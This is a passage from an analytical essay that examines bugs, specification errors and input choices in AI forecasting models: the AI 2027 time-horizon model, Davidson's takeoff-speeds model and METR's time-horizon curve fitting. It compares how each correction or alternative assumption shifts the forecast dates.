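| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research labour | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of computing power | 0 | +2 |
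| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each change and warned that the effects are not precise to within a month or two, so they don't add up exactly. The changes were to the specification and the inputs, and none of them fixed the interpolation bug, which remained after a substantial rewrite of the part of the model that contained it.

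With Lifland's parameters, the time-horizon method's median moved as follows:

| Version | Median arrival |
|---|---|
| April 2025, as published | August 2027 |
| April 2025, with only the interpolation corrected | About May 2028 |
| May 2025 update, with the bug still present | February 2029 |
| All fixes and improvements | November 2029 |

The forecast for a superhuman coder moved 27 months later, to late 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The bug accounts for 9 of the 27 months, whether one corrects it before or after the other changes. The remaining two-thirds or so of the shift comes from modelling choices that the critics changed, so attributing the whole shift to the bug overstates its effect threefold.

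The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, in significant part because its assumed speed-ups before that point were smaller.

### The curve that reaches infinity

The program correctly implements the accelerating curve, which the authors call superexponential. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as the write-up describes. The dispute is over whether that equation reasonably describes AI progress.

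Let T₀ be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The time taken by n doublings is a geometric series:

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α.

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks to zero and the total time approaches T₀ ÷ α. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. A run that starts in April 2025 therefore reaches an infinite time horizon (a finite-time singularity) in January 2029, even without a speed-up from AI research.

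titotal rearranged the series to give the horizon H after t months, starting from H₀:

H = H₀ × (1 − αt ÷ T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α)).

The exponent is about −6.6 when α is 0.1, so H goes to infinity as the bracketed term goes to zero. For 2030 the bracketed term is negative and the formula returns a complex number. The simulation never reaches that point, because it adds up doubling times and stops at the required horizon.

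Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in T₀ ÷ α. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had tried starting the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The reason is clear from a calculation with Lifland's ten-year target, before any speed-ups:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doublings | Accelerating doublings |
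|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, 36 extra doublings add only eight months. A sensitivity test before publication would have revealed this odd behaviour and let the authors decide whether they believed it.

The *Response* says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the calendar date. On this view, an AI with a shorter horizon is at an earlier, slower point on the same curve, so the whole curve should shift to the right. For example, if AI started at 7.5 minutes, one doubling behind, the first doubling would take 5 months instead of 4.5, and the singularity would come after 50 months. If it started at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take 16 years and the singularity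 would be more than 160 years away.

This answers the thought experiment, although the program did not make the adjustment and the April write-up had no instruction for users to make it. The adjustment does not settle how to handle measurement error. If METR's tests had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, the true horizon would be 7.5 minutes, but the observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months because doubling times depend only on ratios. Shifting the curve would contradict the data, so the forecaster would have to keep T₀ and reconsider α, which originally had no uncertainty in the model.

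The underlying disagreement is about why doublings should get easier. One argument, which METR's researchers also made, is that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, has an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI exists, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. titotal objected that even a thousand-year horizon would require extraordinary ability, and that Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted the argument themselves in a footnote. The group now endorses the argument, stressing that a horizon is relative to human performance, so an infinite one requires AI to match people at every task length, not to solve problems of unlimited difficulty. The argument is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration had begun at 15 minutes or that 10% per doubling is the right rate.

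The other argument is that long tasks depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another. An AI that can manage a one-year project may therefore need little improvement to manage a two-year one. titotal thinks the opposite is likely for language models, because they learn from examples, and far fewer exist for year-long projects than for short ones.

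Lifland later checked the 10% figure against his own intuitions. He estimated how much harder some increases in horizon were than others, without seeing what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years implied 30%. By his own judgement, the published curve accelerates too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He kept the curve's form because he found no better one that was equally simple.

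Past data can't settle whether growth in the time horizon will accelerate. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 measurements, and both matched the data almost equally well. The accelerating curve becomes infinite before 2030, while the other puts the horizon at a few months in 2030. The group agrees that many curves fit and says its case rests on the conceptual arguments. It now thinks it should have given acceleration a probability above 45%, so the critique did not persuade it on the point titotal considered most important.

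### Bounties and the decision to publish

The AI Futures Project had advertised payments to people who found problems in its work, and it paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Lifland announced titotal's award in his first reply, citing criticisms of the published graph, the RE-Bench step and one argument for acceleration. He did not cite the odd backcast, which later led to a nine-month change in the median, because nobody yet knew that a bug had caused it.

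titotal did not object to people building rough models. The complaint was that the group had presented a "shoddy toy model" as rigorous research, attached it to a compelling story and promoted it on podcasts, and that readers were making life decisions on the strength of it. titotal advised choosing plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the model was still the best available and challenged others to improve on it. They argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Publishing the model also let others see and correct their reasoning. The blogger Zvi argued similarly in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that posting a wrong answer at length and listening to the feedback is how one gets critiques as thorough as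 titotal's.

Commenters on the EA Forum copy of titotal's post disagreed about whether a poor model is better than none. Ben West asked which less shoddy model people should use. Gregory Lewis suggested using a wide range of models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving this one very little weight. JWS cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that governments' supporters used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Such a model can do harm because people trust a number more than an opinion.

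The group has since conceded part of the complaint about presentation, adding a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The group had never claimed that the forecast was as certain as physics, and the original write-up showed that different forecasters' inputs gave medians from 2027 to 2032. But that range reflected only disagreement over inputs. All the simulations interpolated speed-ups with the same faulty formula, so comparing them could not have revealed the error.

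Uncertainty about AI is a good reason for the rough inputs, and an outsider could examine the model in spare time because the code was public. Neither point explains why the authors skipped the backcast, which titotal ran just by using a negative time step. By the group's own count, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks of publication.

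## Davidson's model of AI takeoff speeds

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff speeds also had public code, which an outsider used to trace the cause of an odd result. Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when AI will be able to do all cognitive work and how long the final stage before that will take. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and then built a website where anyone can change its inputs, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

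### How the model works

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train an AI system, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson splits it into three parts:

effective compute in the largest training run = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. He bases this figure mostly on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast *Biological Anchors*, which compares AI training with the computing done by brains. An AI able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, would need 10^32 FLOP, which is 10,000 times less. Davidson calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap, and considers anything from about 10 to 10^8 plausible. Takeoff is the time between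 automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them.

The model assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate 6% of tasks. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that spending on the largest training run then nearly doubles each year, until that run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. Research on chips and algorithms also gets more money and people.

AI then starts to speed up the research itself. In a simplified version of the model, if AI does a fraction f of research tasks, then

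growth of research input = (1 − f) × growth of human labour + f × growth of effective compute.

If effective compute doubles every year, AI adds more to this growth than new human researchers do once f passes roughly 25%. Davidson thought a threshold of 35% might be more realistic, because the tasks AI can't yet do slow down the rest.

His summary shows how much each part of the model matters to the length of takeoff:

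| Method | Takeoff |
|---|---|
| Gap of four orders of magnitude, crossed at 0.5 a year | 8 years |
| Full model, without AI doing any of the work | About 12 years |
| Full model, with AI automation | About 5 years |
| Median of the Monte Carlo runs | About 3 years |

The model's reported arrival date also varies. The run with best-guess inputs reaches full automation around 2040, while the summary gives a Monte Carlo median of 2043 for the first AI able to do all cognitive tasks. The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045. Checking a correction to the model therefore requires knowing which of these runs it applies to.

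### Harder tasks and an earlier milestone

Suppose a user agrees with Davidson about the compute needed for the easiest 20% of tasks but thinks the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more than he assumed. The user raises the top requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap between the two requirements from 10^4 to 10^7, which leaves the 20% requirement at 10^32. This should presumably not change the date of the 6% milestone, but when an outside reader tried it, the milestone arrived about 2.5 years earlier.

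The reader found the cause in the code. The program first computes a unit, the seventh root of the gap, and then divides the top requirement by a power of that unit:

requirement = top ÷ unit^k, where unit = gap^(1/7).

The power k has a fixed value for each of six levels of automation, and the program interpolates between them on a logarithmic scale. The table gives each requirement as a power of ten. The values in its last column are computed with the reader's alternative code.

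| Tasks automated | k | Best guess | Harder top, original code | Harder top, reader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 4 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 20% | 7 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 6% | interpolated | 30.7 | 29.7 | 30.7 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 0% | 10.5 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 30.0 |

The change raises the unit from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of 10. The requirement for 20% automation stays the same because the larger gap exactly cancels the higher requirement at the top. The 5% level is 2.5 units below the 20% level, so its requirement falls from 1/27 of the 20% requirement to 1/316. The requirement for 6% falls almost tenfold. Effective compute in the model grows about 2.5-fold a year before investors wake up, so a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years, and the automation curve therefore accounts for the whole shift.

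The milestone can come earlier even if the user also makes the 20% level harder to reach. Starting from Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs for the model, the reader raised the top requirement from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 and the gap from 100 to 100,000. This roughly triples the 20% requirement but lowers the 6% requirement by almost two-thirds.

The reader's code calculates the requirements for the lower levels by multiplying the 20% requirement by fixed numbers: 0.139 for 10% of tasks, 0.037 for 5% and 0.01 for 0%. It calculates the 50% requirement as a weighted average of the 20% and 100% requirements. The reader chose the weights so that both programs have the same training requirements at Davidson's best guess, and then compared the programs on two stories about AI.

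In the first story, the hardest tasks turn out to need 1,000 times more compute, as above. The alternative code doesn't change the early milestones and gives a takeoff of 11 years, compared with about 8.6 in the original. Part of the difference is probably because the alternative code raises the 50% level 1,000-fold, while the original code raises it only 19-fold.

In the second scenario, an algorithmic trick lets AI go from automating 20% of tasks to all of them with almost no extra compute, so the gap shrinks to about 1. In the original program, the 6% milestone then comes 3 years later and full automation comes a little over a year earlier. In the alternative, the milestone doesn't move and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. The milestone comes later in the original because a gap of 1 makes the unit 1 as well. All six levels then equal 10^32, and AI goes from automating nothing to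 everything in one step.

### Whether the curve is a bug

The program computes the curve as written, so this isn't an implementation error. Whether it is a specification error depends on what Davidson believed about the easier tasks.

The reader reports a defence of the curve that Davidson made when commenting on the essay before publication. Davidson argued that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% level, we should expect them, other things equal, to be more bunched together below it. By the same logic, a wide spread above 20% suggests a wide spread below, and with the 20% requirement fixed, a wider spread means that the easiest tasks need less compute. On this view, the difficulty of the top tasks is evidence of how much tasks differ in general and doesn't itself make the easy tasks easier.

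That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't fit every reason for changing the gap. The reader imagines someone who concludes that the hardest tasks require reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. AlphaStar, which learned to play a video game this way, took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train as the language model GPT-1, although the two were about the same size. Someone who learns that the last tasks need such training learns little about the compute needed for the first 5%.

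The curve also doesn't match Davidson's expectations. According to the reader, his report says he expected the gap between about 1% and 20% automation to be at least roughly as big as the gap between 20% and 100%. In the code, the gap between 0% and 20% is only half as big as the gap between 20% and 100% on a logarithmic scale. The reader reports that adjusting the multipliers to match Davidson's stated view shortened the timelines by a little over two years. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* says the results "are not sensitive to small variations" in the curve, but doubling the lower part isn't a small variation.

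Davidson therefore seems to have known that the curve was a rough simplification, but he may not have considered one side effect. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes interpolating the requirements between 20% and 100%. Below 20%, the code has no second anchor and extrapolates, and the milestone that triggers the investment boom lies in that range. The AI 2027 speed-up formula also went wrong outside the range between its two fixed points.

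Switching to the reader's code doesn't change the best-guess training requirements, so it gives no reason to move the 2040 date. The difference matters when people enter their own inputs and in the Monte Carlo analysis, which varies the inputs from run to run. The reader compared only single runs, so the effect on the Monte Carlo median is unknown.

A metamorphic test might have raised the question before publication, but Davidson would still have had to decide whether making full automation harder should ever cause an early milestone to arrive sooner.

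The reader also objected to one of Davidson's main conclusions, that a slower takeoff means AI that can do everything arrives earlier, if the compute it needs stays the same. The model does behave this way. With that requirement fixed, a bigger gap between it and the 20% level makes the 20% level easier to reach, so AI starts helping with research sooner. The curve strengthens the effect, so raising the gap 1,000-fold cuts the 5% requirement about 12,000-fold. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer Davidson consulted found the relationship counterintuitive and advised him to point it out wherever it came up.

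To show that the conclusion needn't hold in the real world, the reader widened the gap but also made AI a poorer substitute for human researchers and removed the option of trading training compute for running compute, and full automation came later. Both results are correct outputs of the same program. Davidson's conclusion requires that whatever slows takeoff doesn't change the other inputs, and the reader objects that he never argues for this.

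### New inputs in 2025

New inputs changed the headline date much more. In 2025 John Crox updated the model with Epoch AI's measurements, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Crox raised the annual growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold, with a factor of 4 to 5 from computing power and a factor of about 3 from better algorithms. He also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 to fit that estimate.

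| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Present level of automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then worked out three scenarios, with growth slowing in two of them. Full automation arrived in 2026, 2027–28 and about 2035 in these scenarios, and the mean, 2030, became the new headline date. In Davidson's Monte Carlo, full automation had a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2029 and a 20% chance by late 2032, so the new date was early but within the range he had considered.

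The second change depends heavily on the questionable part of the curve. Crox estimated that the systems of late 2024 were at about 10^27 effective FLOP and used Davidson's figures for the distance from there to full automation. Under the original inputs, AI automates nothing below 10^30, which would include those systems. If Crox's estimate is right, the original curve was badly wrong at the low end.

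Starting from the bottom of the curve also reverses the effect of correcting it. In the original model, stretching the part below 20% to match Davidson's stated view makes early automation easier and brings the date forward. In Crox's version, the bottom is fixed, so the same stretch raises the requirement for full automation about 100-fold. At 12-fold growth a year, that would delay full automation by nearly two years if AI didn't speed up research in the meantime.

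Another weakness is that Crox used an estimate about AI research tasks to set the requirement for all cognitive tasks. Davidson assumed that research on AI software and hardware would be somewhat easier to automate than the wider economy, so Crox's choice probably makes the date too early. The 2.5% is also a judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

### Mistaken or overtaken

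The AI Futures Project writes that compute and algorithms have both improved "faster than they expected", and that the updated model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It doesn't call the old inputs an error. Alexander does use that word, for Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. By his count, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. (His figure for their expectation is higher than Crox's 2.5, but the conclusion is the same.)

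The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Both forecasters left out the growing length of training runs, which probably seemed a harmless simplification. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they actually improved by about 200%. This difference accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

The evidence for the 30% was weak from the start. Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise for it as directly as for a benchmark. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on the subject. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was easy.

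Davidson had reasons to doubt a low figure for software progress in 2023. His own summary says that AI software was "already doubling roughly once per year", but the program's inputs implied an improvement of only about 25% a year. Research effort grew by about 19% a year, and each doubling of effort gave 1.25 doublings of software quality. If software had doubled yearly, effective compute would have grown about 4-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold.

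Davidson's reviewer had also warned that the usual measure understates progress on demanding tasks. The reviewer argued that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older language model design, grows with compute, so a multiplier measured at 10^24 FLOP would be about 150 times too small at 10^36. The software input was therefore doubtful when Davidson set it, although nobody could have known in 2023 that the right figure was 200%.

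The assumption about present automation is easier to defend. Davidson put it below 1% of cognitive work because estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, while automating 1% would have added about $500 billion a year to the world economy. The assumption was reasonable on the evidence at the time, but the AI systems of 2024 made it outdated.

The reviewer listed a lack of validation among the report's weaknesses and suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. Davidson had probably chosen some inputs with those years in mind, but in a run where algorithms improved by 25% a year, progress would still have been well below the 68% a year that Cotra's main source measured between 2012 and 2019.

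## METR's time horizon estimates

METR computes time horizons by fitting a curve to passes and failures, but forecasters often treat them as direct observations. The AI 2027 model starts from one. In January 2026 Cotra used their trend to predict a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the median time to artificial general intelligence at three years, because horizons were growing about tenfold a year. Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting code contained a mistake.

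### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR's test suite has had 228 tasks, in about 80 families of similar tasks, since *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, or a researcher's estimate if METR has no usable times. Each AI system attempts each task several times, typically eight.

METR set out the statistical model in a March 2026 review by Alex Barry. The predicted probability that an AI system completes a task of length t is

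p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each AI system separately, the program should find the h and β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood,

Σ w × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)).

The sum runs over the tasks, S is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the weight w is 1 ÷ √(number of tasks in the family). A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, not 16 times. Solving the first equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

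horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in March 2026 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve gives it a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 37% chance on a 30-hour task, and METR had no tasks longer than that. METR therefore has no data at the lengths where this system nearly always fails, so the horizon estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR also cautioned in January 2026 that the 80% horizon is not fully independent evidence, since the same two parameters produce both horizons.

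The confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap. The program draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts at each drawn task. It recomputes the weights, refits the curve and repeats. Resampling whole families matters because an AI system that fails one task will often fail its near-copies.

METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading systems' horizons against their release dates. In January 2026 this gave a doubling time of 131 days for systems released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the logistic curve makes a system that solves one more task almost certain to continue the trend. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the curve fits don't use release dates, so the exponential growth over time is an empirical finding.

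### The penalty on the slope

Until 3 March 2026, the program maximised something else:

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

Subtracting β² penalises steep curves. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to keep a model from fitting noise, but Barry found no good reason to pull these slopes towards zero. Since METR meant to compute maximum-likelihood estimates, the penalty was an implementation error.

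The penalty applied to the slope, but it also moved the horizons. At the best fit, with or without the penalty, the weighted average of the predicted success rates must equal the weighted average of the observed ones. Flattening the curve lowers the predictions for tasks shorter than the horizon and raises them for longer ones. For a strong AI system, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, so the average prediction would fall too low unless the horizon increased. For a weak system, the horizon has to decrease because most tasks are longer than it.

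The next table shows this for two invented AI systems and six equally weighted tasks, which take people 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes. The flattened curves have the same average success rate as the intended ones, but a slope of 0.7 instead of 0.8.

| AI system | Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Intended | 8.0 hours | 85 minutes |
| Strong | Flattened | 9.1 hours | 76 minutes |
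| Weak | Intended | 5.0 minutes | 53 seconds |
| Weak | Flattened | 4.6 minutes | 38 seconds |

METR's real results followed the same pattern. Removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It changed earlier systems' 50% horizons less, but their 80% horizons more.

A 20% cut is log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.32 doublings, which delays a forecast by about 1.4 months if it starts from the latest horizon and keeps the old doubling time of 4.3 months. The delay is longer if the forecaster also re-estimates the growth rate, because the correction lowered recent horizons more than early ones. A straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives a rough illustration. Lowering only the later point by 20% lengthens the doubling time from 4.3 to about 4.5 months. A horizon of 125 working years, about 14 doublings away, then arrives about four months later than it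 would have without the correction.

Both delays are small compared with the stated uncertainty. The interval that Cotra reported for Opus 4.6 in March 2026, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress. But the bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, because every refit included the same penalty.

A metamorphic test would have been an easy way to find the penalty. Multiplying every weight by ten must leave a maximum-likelihood fit unchanged, because the same curve still fits best. With the penalty, the horizons would have moved, because the data would have counted for more relative to β². METR's fix also increases the data's weight relative to the penalty. The code still contains the penalty, but C is now 100,000, which makes it negligible.

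Barry's review doesn't explain who noticed the mistake or how. METR was open about it, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists "a modelling error correction" among its publications. The update log on METR's time-horizon page records no other correction up to its last entry, on 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

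### Choices that matter as much as the mistake

Finding one mistake led Barry to try other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. The table shows their effects on the estimates for recent AI systems, with the change in the 50% horizon converted to months at 4.3 months per doubling.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | In months | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.7 | Up to 100% higher |
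| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others | 3.2 for Opus 4.6 | Lower for many |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | 0.7–1.0 | Less affected |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | About 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | 2.2, possibly 0–5.7 | About 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |
| No family weights, or no very short tasks | Changes by less than 10% | Under 0.7 | Changes by less than 10% |

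Several of these choices could therefore move Opus 4.6's horizon further than the mistake did. They mostly lower the 50% horizon, and METR's intervals are wide enough to include most of the results.

The logistic curve fails a predictive check. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

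This happens because the log-likelihood drops sharply when a confident prediction is wrong. If the curve predicts 99.9% on a task and the system succeeds 90% of the time, the log-likelihood is 0.37 per attempt lower than with a prediction of 90%. Predicting 40% where the true rate is 50% lowers it by only 0.02. Fitting therefore flattens the curve, which reduces overconfidence on short tasks at the expense of accuracy on long ones. When the failures on short tasks are removed, the slope rises from about 0.6 to about 0.9, and the predicted success rate on a 30-hour task drops from 37% to about 25%. The code does what its authors intended here, so this is a specification error. Its effect is about 1.8 months for Opus 4.6, larger than that of the penalty, but Barry found no substantial reduction for any other system.

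Barry compared curve shapes by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and measuring its errors on the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope for all AI systems did best on both error measures, which suggests estimating a slope for each system mostly adds noise. Several other shapes did about as well as METR's. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours.

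In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian found further evidence for using a shared slope, which beat METR's method on 11 of their 12 cross-validated scores. Their own two models, which also allow a nonlinear relation between task length and difficulty, both beat the plain shared slope on all 12. For some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's time-horizon page still describes fitting a curve to each system separately.

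Their reanalysis includes another failed predictive check. If attempts at the same task were independent, as the likelihood assumes, about 60% of the sets of attempts should be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. According to METR's page, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks. METR's intervals partly allow for this by resampling whole tasks and task families, but the curve doesn't.

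A small number of tasks can have a large effect on a time horizon estimate. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench. On four of these five, success rates rose from 0–50% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 86–100% with Opus 4.6. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Barry thinks the gains are probably genuine.

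### Uncertain human times

Barry was least sure about the task lengths. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the rest. Barry calculated that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Because the lengths are noisy, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be shorter than listed, so an AI system that completes them gets a 50% horizon that is too long.

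The noise can't be removed directly, so Barry used a method called SIMEX to estimate the horizon without it. Barry created 200 datasets at each of several levels of extra noise, refitted the curve to each, and extended the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered METR's figure by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the shared-slope figure by 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the two figures nearly agree after the correction. However, the extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain had effects ranging from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon.

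Barry did not account for people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) did so in November and found that this raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring a forecast forward by about 1.5 to 2.4 months. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. A consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction and a forecast by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, but the reanalysis did not test for this. AI wrote practically all of the reanalysis code, so that code needs verification as much as METR's does.

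Changing the tasks affected the trend more than removing the penalty did. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR described this as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a 26% higher growth rate. Over ten doublings, the new figure moves a forecast 11 months earlier, which is about eight times the delay from removing the penalty. METR considers the new suite an improvement but thinks it likely that the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so neither doubling time is an error.

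### Four growth curves for the same data

METR estimates each AI system's time horizon first and then fits the trend. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted both together using a Bayesian item response model, the kind of model examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In this model, an AI system's ability depends partly on its release date. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

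Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability. On a cross-validation score that measures how well a model predicts results it has not seen, they differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. They produced very different dates for the 50% horizon, shown here with 95% intervals:

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
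| Linear (constant doubling time) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss used a time horizon of 125 years as a possible threshold for the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The linear and quadratic curves reach that threshold 31 months apart. The linear curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

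Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date, as the accelerating version of AI 2027 does. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss refitted all four curves to the combined old and new data. Their scores differed by at most about 3 points, so adding the earlier systems did not settle the choice between them. None of the smooth curves fit a visible kink in the data well.

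### What an 80% horizon measures

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. This claim depends on the difference between "typical" and "marginal" horizons. The typical 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

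The two definitions give different 80% horizons because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For example, an AI system might succeed on an average one-hour task 80% of the time, which is 4-to-1 odds. If its odds are eight times better on easier one-hour tasks and eight times worse on harder ones, its success rates are 97% and 33%. With half the tasks easier and half harder, the overall rate is 65%, so the marginal 80% horizon must be shorter than an hour. If the odds on an average task are even instead, the two groups' success rates are 89% and 11%, which average 50%, so the two definitions agree at 50%.

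For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's original estimate was 15 minutes. Moss describes the marginal horizon as roughly 15 times shorter than METR's estimate, but it is nearly 19 times shorter. Using marginal horizons delays the 125-year crossing by 10 months with the quadratic curve and 20 months with the linear one, although Moss summarizes the effect as no more than about a year.

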